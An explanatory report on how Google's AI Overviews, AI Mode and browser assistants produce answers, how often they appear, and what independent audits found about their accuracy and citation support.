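# Large language models in search engines and browsers: what people rely on, how far the answers can be trusted, and what follows

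## How a search engine or browser produces an AI answer

An AI answer is text that a large language model writes in reply to a search or a question about a web page. Microsoft and Google began adding such answers to their search engines in 2023, and browsers with built-in assistants appeared the same year. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear on ordinary results pages without the user asking for them, and Google says more than two billion people see them. Google also offers AI Mode, a conversational search in which the answer replaces most of the links and the user can ask follow-up questions. Microsoft's Bing and the start-up Perplexity offer similar answers, and several browsers now include an assistant that answers questions about the open page.

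Before that, a search engine's main product was a ranked list of links. Software visits web pages, stores their contents in an index, and ranks them by how well they seem to fit a query. The user sees the names of some sites with a line or two from each. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes this as an arrangement in which Google selected the candidates and users decided which to open and believe.

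An AI answer does much of the reading and comparing that users would otherwise do themselves. The public broadcaster GBH (2026) pointed out that a chatbot is likely to give a summary with a few links, while a web search gives many pages of them. When two pages disagree, a list of results shows both, but someone who reads only a summary learns of the disagreement only if the model mentions it. With a list, however, a question that touches several subjects may take several searches and a good deal of reading. Google uses such questions to make its case for the product in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). Users cannot switch AI Overviews off, according to the help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, but after each search they can choose a "Web" filter that leaves only text links.

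### One question through the system

Suppose someone with a cold types "can I take ibuprofen with a cold remedy?" The right answer depends on the remedy. Some already contain ibuprofen, so taking both means a double dose. Others contain paracetamol, which most adults can combine with ibuprofen. Many remedies also include a decongestant that people with high blood pressure should avoid.

Google's most recent account of what happens next is *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a page for website owners from November 2026. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, by the trade journalist Schwartz (2026), reproduces its main steps.

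Google says it shows an AI Overview only when the overview adds something to the ordinary results and the company has high confidence in its quality. It tries not to show overviews on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may withhold them for breaking news. Questions about medicines can still get an overview. Google classes them as "Your Money or Your Life" topics, for which it says it demands more reliable sources and often adds advice to consult an expert. Google needs a draft before it can judge its confidence in a response, so part of the decision to show an overview probably comes late, and the November 2026 page does place a set of checks between drafting and display. In AI Mode, where the user has already chosen an AI answer, Google answers far more queries and shows links instead when its confidence is low.

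For an AI Overview, Google's systems next look at the ranked results for the query as typed and check that they are relevant. The model may also run further searches, which Google calls query fan-out. A guide that Google (2026) announced in May gives the example of a person who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. For the ibuprofen question, plausible extra searches would be "cold remedies that contain ibuprofen", "ibuprofen with decongestant" and "maximum daily dose of ibuprofen".

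Because of fan-out, an answer can draw on pages that are not among the results listed under it. Xu and colleagues found that almost 30% of the sites cited in AI Overviews were absent from the first page of results for the same query, and they infer that Google selects sources by a mechanism separate from its ranking. Fan-out alone would produce some of that difference, since a search for the maximum dose brings up different pages from a search for the original question.

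Google passes snippets from the search results to the model, which bases the overview on them. Google's guide for website owners more broadly describes reviewing "specific information" from the retrieved pages. Neither description gives the length of the extracts, which matters because the model may never receive the sentence about decongestants if it is three paragraphs below the extract. The tool Microsoft sells to developers who want answers based on Bing works similarly. According to the trade site PPC Land, it gives the model relevant chunks from five results by default and fifty at most. Google's AI Mode also uses sources other than web pages, including the company's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things.

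Engineers use the term "retrieval-augmented generation" for finding documents first and then writing an answer from them. Google uses "grounding" as another name for this technique. Researchers also call a single claim grounded if the pages cited for it support it.

### What the model does when it writes

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Training on a very large body of text sets those probabilities. The program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Google's *Learn about generative AI* gives the example of "Harry", after which a model might predict "Styles" or "Potter". The program can pick a different likely word each time, which is one reason the same question can produce differently worded answers.

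This procedure does not include looking up facts. A good model can still answer many questions correctly, because facts that occur often in the training text make the matching words probable. The ibuprofen question may well be one of them. But the prose is just as fluent where the training text was thin, out of date or contradictory. Google gives the example of a user who asks who will win women's gymnastics at the 2032 Olympics and gets an answer. Such a result is usually called a hallucination, meaning a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026) records that Google was still explaining hallucination in the same terms in October 2026.

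With retrieval, the model receives the question together with extracts from web pages, such as a pharmacy's website and a page of official health advice. The most probable continuation is then usually one that repeats or paraphrases those extracts. The extracts can also be newer than the training text, and the reader can check them.

The model still writes in the same way when it is given extracts, and nothing stops it from using words that the extracts don't support. Where they don't cover a point, it can fill the gap with patterns from its training. Google Cloud's *Grounding*, a page for software developers, says that the technique "reduces the chances" of invention, and elsewhere Google Cloud warns that such an application can be only as good as its retrieval. An article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes an early study of Bing Chat and three rival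 services in which the researcher Nelson Liu noted that readers can't easily tell how much of a response rests on the search results and how much the model generated by itself.

Google also tries to make AI Mode's answers more accurate through reinforcement learning, a training method in which the model produces many answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. For AI Mode, the system rewards statements that are more likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supports. Google acknowledges that AI Mode may still, in rare cases, present inaccurate information with confidence.

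Google has used the word "hallucinate" in two senses, though the difference matters little to someone relying on an answer about medicine. When Google (2024) wrote that AI Overviews generally do not hallucinate, it meant that they seldom make things up. It attributed most errors to misinterpreted queries, missed nuances on web pages, or a lack of good pages. The 2025 document uses the word for any inaccurate statement that AI Mode presents confidently.

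### Citations and display

According to Google, the model writes the response from the search results, then cites and links to pages that support it. Google calls this corroboration. Xu and colleagues understand the design as meant to let readers trace every claim to a particular source.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes one way to do the matching. Its tool for developers takes a candidate answer and a set of reference texts, and scores how well the texts support the answer. Developers can set a threshold for citations so that a chatbot can filter out poorly supported claims. The tool is separate from Search, which may work differently. In any system of this type, raising the threshold excludes more weak matches but also removes true statements that no extract closely supports.

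Google then chooses which links to show and whether to present them as small icons within the text, grouped cards, or an expandable row of sources. Its systems weigh relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sites. *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google moved inline links higher up in more of its answers in October 2026. Google promised clearer links and more context about sources in its own notice, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026).

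Google cuts off long overviews by default, and the software that Xu and colleagues used had to click "Show more" to collect the full text. A warning about remedies that already contain ibuprofen could therefore be in the answer but hidden until the reader clicks.

Outsiders cannot see much of this process. Xu and colleagues note that Google does not publish the criteria and thresholds that decide when an overview appears, so they had to infer them from tens of thousands of searches. Google also has not published how many extra searches the model runs or how it generates them, according to the reference site *Query Fan-Out*. The passage on links lists the factors but not their weights. Google rejects the general charge of secrecy. In *Annex 3* (2026), a submission to the British competition authority, it argued that it already gives publishers abundant free information about its ranking criteria.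 There is also a decent argument for withholding some details, because exact rules would help people who produce masses of pages to match fan-out searches, a practice Google's guide already warns site owners against. Still, an outsider who finds a wrong answer has only the text and the cited pages, and usually cannot tell which step failed.

### Where an error can enter

The wording of a question can skew the answer. Google acknowledges that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may bring different responses. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a cold remedy could get a more reassuring answer than someone who asks whether it is dangerous, even if every page involved is accurate. In AI Mode, earlier questions can also skew the answer, because the system may carry over their context when the user meant to change the subject. After a question about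 a child's fever, the ibuprofen answer might give a child's dose.

Retrieval can bring up the wrong page. The best-known case dates from May 2024, when users asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly any serious pages address that question, a gap that search engineers call a data void. The AI Overview drew on and linked to a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website. Another overview recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza, advice that Google traced to jokes in a discussion forum. In the rocks case, retrieval worked as intended and supplied the error. The claim was grounded in its source but false, so checking the answer against that source would not have caught the error. For ibuprofen, the equivalent would be a forum post by somebody who took both medicines and felt fine, or a page about a brand that has different ingredients in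 another country.

An answer based on a good page can still be wrong, because the model can misread the page. Google admitted a small number of such cases in 2024. A pharmacy's page might explain that one version of a remedy contains ibuprofen and another does not, and the answer might swap the two.

Dropped conditions are harder to catch. Suppose a source states that adults can take ibuprofen with a paracetamol-based remedy unless they have a stomach ulcer or are pregnant, and the summary leaves out the exceptions. The omission could harm the people those exceptions protect, but a tool that checks each statement in the answer against the sources would miss it, because the source supports everything that remains in the summary.

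Finally, an answer can link a claim to a page that does not support it. For example, the model might add from its training that one should wait six hours between doses of ibuprofen, and the system might attach a page about ibuprofen that gives no interval. The advice could be correct but would still be ungrounded, and the link would wrongly suggest that it had been checked against the page. The study that Stanford HAI describes measured "citation recall", the share of generated statements that the citations fully support. Xu and colleagues separate claims that conflict with the cited page from claims that the page does not address, though the second group can include claims supported by text that their software failed to retrieve.

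### From featured snippets to browser assistants

Google put answers above its links well before language models wrote them. A featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from a web page and shows at the top with a link. No model rephrases the passage, but it can still come from a bad page or lose its context. According to Moon in *Google's Search AI Now Looks for General Consensus*, Google began in August 2022 to check whether several sources agreed on a snippet's main point, and cut snippets for questions with false premises by 40%. The question about eating rocks also has a false premise, so Google had faced this problem in its older product nearly two years earlier.

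Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023. Google followed in May with a test version of AI-written answers, the Search Generative Experience, which it presented in *An overview of SGE* (2023). A year later it renamed the feature AI Overviews and released it to everyone in the United States.

The answers about rocks and glue came to light within about two weeks. Google replied that many of the screenshots were fake, including some on smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, but accepted that others were real. It announced more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and user-generated content, and tighter limits on when overviews appear, with further refinements for health. Google also offered two reassurances, which give little evidence of accuracy. It said it had found content policy violations on fewer than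 one in seven million unique queries with an overview, but that figure covers harmful or obscene material and excludes ordinary mistakes. It also said overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but gave no accuracy rate for either.

AI Mode began in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers. Google opened it to all users in the United States on 20 May 2025 and expanded it to over 40 more countries that October, according to PPC Land (2026). The average AI Mode query is three times as long as a traditional search query, according to Google data reported in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026).

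In May 2026 Google joined AI Overviews and AI Mode. Its announcement, *A new era for AI Search*, describes a larger search box and a way to ask a follow-up question directly from an AI Overview, which takes the user into AI Mode and keeps the context. In July, Google's chief executive spoke of one seamless search experience (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). The boundary between the two products matters when interpreting the research, because a person may now start with a summary they did not request and then choose to continue into a conversation.

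The underlying model also keeps changing, so a measured error rate applies only to the period in which it was measured. AI Mode started on a version of Gemini 2.0, Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default in May 2026, and Schwartz mentions a Gemini 4 update to Search in November.

Browsers adopted the same technology almost as early as search engines. From 2023, Microsoft's browser, Edge, had a chat sidebar that could answer questions about the open page. In 2025, Perplexity released its browser Comet in July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas in October, and Google built Gemini into Chrome. Google's new search box also accepts open Chrome tabs as input. When someone asks an assistant about an open page, the engine can't introduce an error by choosing the wrong page, but the assistant can still misread the page or leave out conditions. Browser agents, which can also carry out tasks for the user,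 read a page in several ways. Google lists screenshots, the page's underlying structure of elements, and the accessibility tree, a simplified outline that browsers also supply to screen readers for blind people.

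## How often people are shown AI answers

Google decides whether to show an AI Overview for each search and in each country, so the rapid spread of these summaries since 2024 is poor evidence of how many people wanted them.

### Google's user figures

Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), published for its developer conference in May, reports more than 2.5 billion monthly active users for AI Overviews and more than one billion for AI Mode. Pichai gave the same figure for AI Mode in July. The Gemini app, Google's separate chatbot, had 650 million monthly users in autumn 2025 and 950 million in July 2026. It passed one billion in August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026).

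The people counted in these figures chose to use AI to different degrees. Gemini users opened a chatbot. Most AI Mode users chose it, although some now arrive by typing a follow-up question under an overview. Someone can become a user of AI Overviews just by searching for something that Google decides to answer with an overview. The figures also overlap, because one person can use all three products in a month.

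A monthly active user is normally anyone who used a product at least once in the month, so a person who scrolled past one overview counts the same as a person who reads ten a day and acts on them. In *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, PC Gamer asked how Google defines "active" and how many of these users don't know how to avoid the overviews.

Google's AI overviews can reach most people even though they appear on a minority of searches. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues analysed Pew Research Center data on a month of browsing by a representative panel of 900 American adults. About 18% of the panel's Google searches in March 2025 produced an overview. According to *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025), an article on the same data, 58% of the panel made at least one such search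 that month. If every search had an 18% chance of producing an overview, a person who made ten searches a month would have an 86% chance of getting at least one. The panel's figure is lower partly because only 647 of the 900 members had any Google searches recorded.

Daily figures would measure reliance better, but Google publishes few of them. Pichai said in July that the Gemini app's daily users had tripled in a year, without giving the number. Rijo (2026) noted in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the October results contained no daily figure for the app either. Mohan says AI Mode queries have more than doubled every quarter since launch but gives no starting figure.

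Google also points to total searches. *"Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search"* (Kanchwala, October 2026) reported that Pichai credited AI features with the strongest growth in search queries in five years. That growth suggests that the summaries have not driven large numbers of people away from Google. It is weaker evidence that they caused people to search more, because search use also hit a record during the 2026 World Cup and a follow-up question in AI Mode may count as an additional query. Even if people did search more, that would not show whether they believed the answers.

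### The same searches a year apart

The activation rate is the share of searches in a sample that bring up an AI Overview. It can rise because Google shows overviews more readily, or because people phrase their searches differently. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ruled out the second cause by running the same queries in 2024 and 2025.

The researchers drew 11,372 English queries, which they round to 12,000, at random from nine collections. Nearly nine in ten came from three large sets of questions and searches: Google's Natural Questions, Microsoft's MS MARCO and a set of questions from the website Quora. A commercial service submitted each query to Google as if from a chosen country, and they recorded whether Google returned an overview.

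The first round ran from 8 October to 8 November 2024 in the seven countries where, according to the paper, Google offered AI Overviews: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and Indonesia. The researchers repeated it there from 28 August to 5 September 2025. In October and November 2025 they ran the queries in another 236 countries and territories, bringing the total to about 2.8 million searches.

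In the United States the activation rate rose from 42% to 67%. It also rose in the other six countries, with relative increases ranging from 44% in the United Kingdom to 82% in Brazil. By late 2025, 229 of the 243 countries received overviews, most of them on 55% to 70% of the queries. But Iceland, where almost everyone is online, got them on only 7.4% of queries, and Somalia on 8.3%. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba got none. The paper does not explain these exclusions. US sanctions might account for Iran and Cuba, and China blocks Google's search engine, but neither reason fits France or Turkey.

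The growth from seven countries to 229 is slightly uncertain because the researchers did not test the other 236 countries in 2024 and relied instead on where the feature was publicly available. The use of English queries is a bigger limitation. For example, the results for Japan come from English searches made there, and people who search in Japanese may see overviews more or less often.

How often overviews appeared also depended on the topic. Across the countries that had them in 2025, Google showed overviews for 65% of general knowledge queries and 58% of health queries, but only 13% of shopping queries. The country a search came from predicted an overview better than either its topic or its wording did.

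Aral and colleagues attribute the rise to Google's policies or its technology, because the queries stayed the same. That is reasonable, but an outsider can't easily separate the two. Google withholds overviews when its confidence is low, so a better model could raise the activation rate without any change in policy.

### The jump in Covid answers

The largest change was in queries that mention Covid or coronavirus, where the share that produced an overview rose from about 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. The paper describes this change as global, but the chart for this comparison covers only the original seven countries.

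Aral and colleagues offer a political explanation. Under President Biden, the White House pressed online platforms to curb misinformation about Covid. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump signed an order that condemned and ended this policy. Exposure to AI answers about Covid then jumped "almost overnight", according to the paper.

There is good evidence that Google had been treating Covid as a special case. The sample contained only 74 Covid queries, but the share that brought up overviews rose from 1% to 66%, which is far too large a change to be chance. A general expansion can't explain the rise, because other health queries already brought up overviews 51% of the time in 2024, and their rate rose by 42%, to about 72%. Covid started far below other health topics and ended close to them, which suggests that Google removed a specific restriction.

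The evidence about Google's motive is much weaker. The researchers took no measurements between early November 2024 and late August 2025, so they could not have observed an overnight change. Google might have lifted the restriction at any point in those nearly ten months, including before Trump took office. The order addressed federal agencies and did not require Google to do anything. The paper also overstates the ruling in *Murthy v. Missouri* when it says the Supreme Court largely upheld the President's right to set the earlier policy. The Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and did not decide whether the government's pressure was lawful.

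The change could have happened whoever won the election. Google says it is cautious about sensitive and fast-changing topics. Covid was clearly such a topic during the pandemic, but by 2025 Google may have decided that it no longer was. Google had also tightened its treatment of health questions after the embarrassing errors of May 2024, only a few months before the first round of searches, and it may have relaxed those limits as its models improved.

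Later data are ambiguous. In spring 2026, more than a year after the order, Xu and colleagues found overviews on only 7.5% of trending queries about politics, compared with 26.6% for health. If Google had been lifting restrictions to avoid accusations of censorship, one might expect it to have lifted those on politics too. But a company worried about political criticism might think it safest to avoid answering political queries.

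Political pressure may well have played a part, but the study can't separate it from other explanations. Daily searches through the winter of 2024–25 and a comparison with other disputed medical topics would have helped. The study also found that Google's AI answers about Covid displayed references only 50% of the time, compared with 92% for other subjects, which probably matters more than the motive to people who read the answers.

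### Why the published rates differ

Published estimates of how often searches in the United States produce an AI answer range from 13.7% to 67%. All of them can be right, because the researchers used very different sets of searches.

Xu and colleagues collected trending Google queries each day for 40 days in 2026. Just over half were about sport. Someone who types the names of two teams probably wants the score, which Google can display in other ways. Two-word queries made up 41% of the sample and brought up an AI overview 3.4% of the time. The overall rate of overviews also varied with the news, reaching 32.1% on the day of the Artemis II launch.

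Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to record the everyday searches of Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Overviews appeared, or would have appeared if the extension had not hidden them, on about 42% of 70,132 searches. PPC Land reports that a revised version from June puts the rate at about 41% of 68,089 searches. The 42% figure matches the American rate that Aral and colleagues measured in 2024 only by coincidence.

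| Study | Searches | Date | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Those of a representative US panel | March 2025 | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues, US results | A fixed set, two-thirds of them questions | August–September 2025 | 67% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Those of US desktop Chrome users | January–February 2026 | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending US queries, half of them about sport | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |

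Much of the difference comes from how many of the queries are questions. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 64.7% of queries that began with a question word such as "how" or "is", and on 9.5% of the rest. If *q* is the share of questions in a sample, then:

activation rate = *q* × 64.7% + (1 − *q*) × 9.5%

In the sample, 4,198 of the 55,393 queries were questions, so *q* is 7.6%. Questions contribute 4.9 percentage points and other queries 8.8, which add up to the published 13.7%. If half the queries had been questions, the same two rates would have given 37.1%, without any change in how Google treated each query.

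Two-thirds of the queries that Aral and colleagues used were questions. Putting that share into the formula gives about 46%, still 21 points below their American rate. The non-questions probably account for most of the remaining gap. "Causes of the French Revolution" and the name of a basketball team both count as non-questions, but a summary is far more useful for the first. In the seven countries that Aral and colleagues searched twice, statements brought up overviews 45% of the time in 2025, and navigational queries, meant to reach a particular website, did so 15% of the time. The combined rate for non-questions was about 34%, compared with 9.5% among the trending queries.

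The same reasoning applies to the 42% from real users. At the rates for trending queries, 59% of their searches would have to be questions to produce that figure, which seems too many. The users' searches that weren't questions probably also differed from the trending ones. PPC Land notes that 71% of the searches in the revised paper were informational, meaning the person wanted to find something out. Many such searches are not worded as questions. Agarwal and Sen attribute the gap between their rate and the 67% to the mix of queries.

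Pew's 18% is harder to reconcile with the 42%, since both come from people's own searches. Google was expanding the feature during the ten months between the two, but 60% growth, as seen for the fixed set of queries in the United States, would have raised 18% to only about 29%. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the participants, since Pew's panel was representative of American adults, while Agarwal and Sen accepted only people who passed a minimum level of browsing activity. The methods also differed, as Chapekis and colleagues collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the month of browsing had ended, so some pages may not have matched what the panel saw. PPC Land reports that Google publicly objected to Pew's findings on clicks, saying they rested on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

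Of the four rates, 42% is probably the best estimate of the share of an ordinary person's searches that bring up an overview, at least for Americans on desktop computers in early 2026. The fixed set of queries is better for measuring change over time. None of the four rates is a good guide to how often a person with a particular need will see overviews. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit by Hu and colleagues in which overviews appeared on 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy.

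The phrasing of a query also affects whether an overview appears. Among trending queries, overviews appeared for 84.3% of those beginning with "how" and 47.9% of those beginning with "who". They appeared for 58.1% of queries of six or more words, whether or not these were questions. Xu and colleagues suggest that less experienced searchers may see more AI answers because they are more likely to type a full question than a few keywords. If people are moving towards longer questions, as Google says, they will see more AI answers even if Google doesn't change its policy.

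Google could settle most of this from its own records. Aral and colleagues want search companies to publish the share of queries with AI answers every quarter, broken down by market and topic.

### Switching the answers off

Google's "Web" filter works for only one search at a time, so people who never want to see an overview need a workaround. The PC Gamer writer relied on Bye Bye, Google AI, a Chrome extension that hides the overviews. Adding "udm=14" to the web address of a Google search also brings up a page of plain links, and some extensions add it automatically.

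People use these workarounds when they dislike a change enough. Agarwal and Sen sent one group of participants to AI Mode for every search, and many of them installed another extension that added the code. But AI Mode changes the page far more than an overview does, and participants who saw ordinary overviews left the study at about the same rate as those whose overviews the researchers had hidden.

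An extension helps only people who know about it, and only in the browser where they install it. Everyone else gets Google's default. It is unclear whether Google still counts people as active users of AI Overviews when an extension hides them.

Microsoft has built answers from its Copilot assistant into Bing's results. Some smaller companies offer a permanent setting for controlling AI answers, which Google lacks. In 2025, DuckDuckGo let users choose how often AI answers appeared, including never, and Brave Search let users turn them off. People who use Perplexity or ChatGPT's search function are looking for an AI answer.

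## Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

In 2026, two groups outside Google tried to measure how often AI Overviews are wrong and whether their links support what they say. Oumi, an AI start-up working for the New York Times, searched Google for questions whose answers were already known. This let it test whether the overviews were true, but only for one unusual set of questions. Xu and colleagues took the overviews they had collected from trending searches and compared them, claim by claim, with the pages they cited. These searches were more ordinary, but the comparison tests only whether an overview agrees with its sources.

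### Oumi's test with known answers

Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024 to test language models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives examples such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" Contractors wrote each question to have a single answer that should not change over time. OpenAI kept a question only if a second contractor independently reached the same answer.

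Oumi ran the searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Webb (2026) describes the steps in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Software entered each question in a browser and tried again several times if no overview appeared. It then expanded the overview, took a screenshot and converted the image to text. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the text with SimpleQA's reference answer, and Oumi's own HallOumi++ judged whether the cited sources supported each sentence of the overview.

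The Times article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October and 91% in February. Over the same four months, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

These percentages are based on fewer answers than the 4,326 searches. According to Webb, Oumi could assess only 1,609 of the February overviews, because it kept only those whose citations all pointed to a specific passage that the software could find. Of these, 9% gave a wrong answer, 39% were correct and fully supported, and 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim.

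The rise from 37% to 56% comes from only 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds. The Times describes the two percentages as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's breakdown they are shares of all 158. Among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. With so few questions, the 19-point rise has a margin of error of roughly 11 points in either direction, so support probably did get worse on these questions, but the size of the change is uncertain. Accuracy on the same 158 questions rose from 89% to 94%, which is about eight fewer wrong answers.

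Webb suggests that Gemini 3 may hallucinate more because it reasons at greater length, as people have observed with other models. Longer answers could also explain the increase. Oumi counted an overview as fully supported only if every claim in it was, so an overview with five claims is more likely to fail than one with two, even if each claim is equally likely to be supported. Webb does not give the length of the October answers, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

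### Google's objections

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study "has serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and that its questions do not reflect what people search for.

Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty, mostly because a question is ambiguous or reputable sources disagree. They based the estimate on 1,000 questions that OpenAI had a third contractor answer. If Google answered all the faulty questions correctly and Oumi marked them all wrong, the true error rate in February would be 6% instead of 9%.

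Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own researchers' 1,000-question version of SimpleQA. Haas, Yona and colleagues (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025) removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded) and corrected or dropped questions whose sources conflicted. Webb replies that the choice of version hardly matters, because Gemini models' scores on the two differ by only about three points.

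That reply is weaker than it looks, because Haas and colleagues deliberately kept the new version difficult. Sorting out the conflicting sources and allowing a range for numerical answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. They then discarded questions that all the leading models answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6. The faults in SimpleQA had therefore lowered Gemini's score by a few points, but the harder selection of questions obscured this. Gemini was tested without search, so these scores don't show how much the faults lowered the score of Google's overviews in Oumi's test. The faults also can't easily explain the improvement between October and February, since they were present both times.

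Google has a better case when it objects that the test questions differ from what people search for. The contractors kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, and as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out, this raises the failure rate. A search for a film's cast is easier to answer. But SimpleQA is also easier for a search engine than many real searches, because each question is supposed to have one undisputed answer and Wikipedia is one of the sources for about 80% of them. Neither is true of a question about whether two medicines can be taken together safely, or about a story that broke an hour ago. The error rate on ordinary searches could therefore be lower or higher than 9%.

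Other critics asked how one AI model can check another. This is a minor problem for the accuracy figure, because comparing a short answer with a reference answer is easy. Wei and colleagues read 300 answers that an AI grader had marked this way and disagreed with two of its marks. Deciding whether a web page supports a sentence takes more judgement, and Oumi's published check of HallOumi covers only 25 correct overviews. In that check, HallOumi made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negative ones.

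The Decoder also notes that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results. Web pages contain mistakes too, and people can misread them. Without that comparison, we can't tell from a 9% error rate whether the overviews leave people better or worse informed.

### Checking 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 overviews from 40 days of trending searches. They used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, in two stages.

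In the first stage, the model split each overview into claims that state one fact each and make sense on their own. An overview about the 2026 National Football League draft became 13 claims, including that the draft would take place in Pittsburgh, that the first round would begin on a Thursday night, and that ABC would broadcast it. Its instructions were to skip opinions, vague statements and advice to the reader. Skipping advice matters more for practical questions, because the audit may never have checked sentences like "Avoid this remedy if you have high blood pressure."

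In the second stage, the model received the claims together with the full text of every cited page that the researchers could collect. It gave each claim one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. |
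| Ambiguous | The cited pages contradict each other | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon |
| Omitted | No collected text mentions it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 |

Claims with the last three labels make up the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. Ambiguous and incorrect claims together account for 4.1% of the total.

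Two people checked samples of the model's work. In 100 overviews, they found fault with only 24 of 1,379 extracted claims, but the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six. They also reviewed 100 labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. The other two labels were too favorable to Google. The reviewers agreed with all 20 labels for omitted claims, but this may be weak evidence that those labels were right. They worked from the pages the model had matched to each claim, and the model was instructed to match no pages to an omitted claim. Unless the reviewers went back to all the cited pages, they could not have noticed a supporting passage that the model had missed.

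For the 4.1%, at least one page that Google cited contradicts the claim. In the Artemis II example, the pages explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Readers can't notice such a mistake unless they open the source. However, a conflict does not always make the overview false, because where two cited pages disagree, it may have followed the right one.

For the 7.0%, the model found nothing about the claim in the text that the researchers had collected. Such a claim can be true, and a cited page may even contain it. The researchers did not collect posts or videos from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which received 14.2% of the citations, and they could read only the visible part of 262 paywalled pages. Weather claims were also hard to check because Google takes the figures from a data feed, and the forecast on the cited page had often changed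 by the time the researchers' software opened it. Only 48% of claims in the climate category counted as supported, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their method.

They also estimated how much the missing social media pages could matter. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If that page supported the claim every time, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. This assumption is too generous to Google, because a claim that contradicts one cited page still contradicts it even if a missing page supports the claim. Applying the assumption only to the omitted claims lowers the share to about 6.7%.

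An average overview contained 13 claims, so even a low rate of unsupported claims affects many overviews. Every claim had support in 42% of overviews. That share would have been only about 22% if the unsupported claims had been scattered at random, so they were concentrated in certain overviews. In 2.7% of overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

### Why the rates of support differ

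Oumi found support for 67% of claims, while Xu and colleagues found it for 89%. In a later study, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 3,611 health questions. Using overviews from September 2026, they estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements they could check.

| | Searches | Text used for checking | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
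| Webb | Obscure factual questions | The exact passages that the links point to | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries | The full text of all pages cited in the overview | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | The pages cited for that statement | 57% |

The choice of text probably explains much of the gap. If a link leads to one paragraph of an article and the supporting sentence is three paragraphs further down, Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported, but Oumi would not. Oumi's standard is closer to what someone finds when they click a link and read the highlighted passage. Xu and colleagues' standard suits a reader who is willing to go through all eight or so sources.

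The measured failure rate also depends on how finely the text is divided. A sentence with two supported claims and one unsupported claim counts as one failure if checked whole, but as two passes and one failure if split. Oumi checked about three claims per overview. Agnoli and colleagues divided each overview into about seven statements and could check only half of them, while Xu and colleagues checked 13 claims.

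The results also depend on which model is used as the judge. Agnoli and colleagues used the public version of HallOumi, which rated only 47% of the statements as supported. When they checked 100 statements by hand, their verdicts differed from the model's on 19, and in 16 of those they found support where the model had found none. Correcting for this strictness raised the estimate to 57%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. The same correction may not apply to Oumi's newer HallOumi++, but the result is a reason to check more than 25 overviews by hand.

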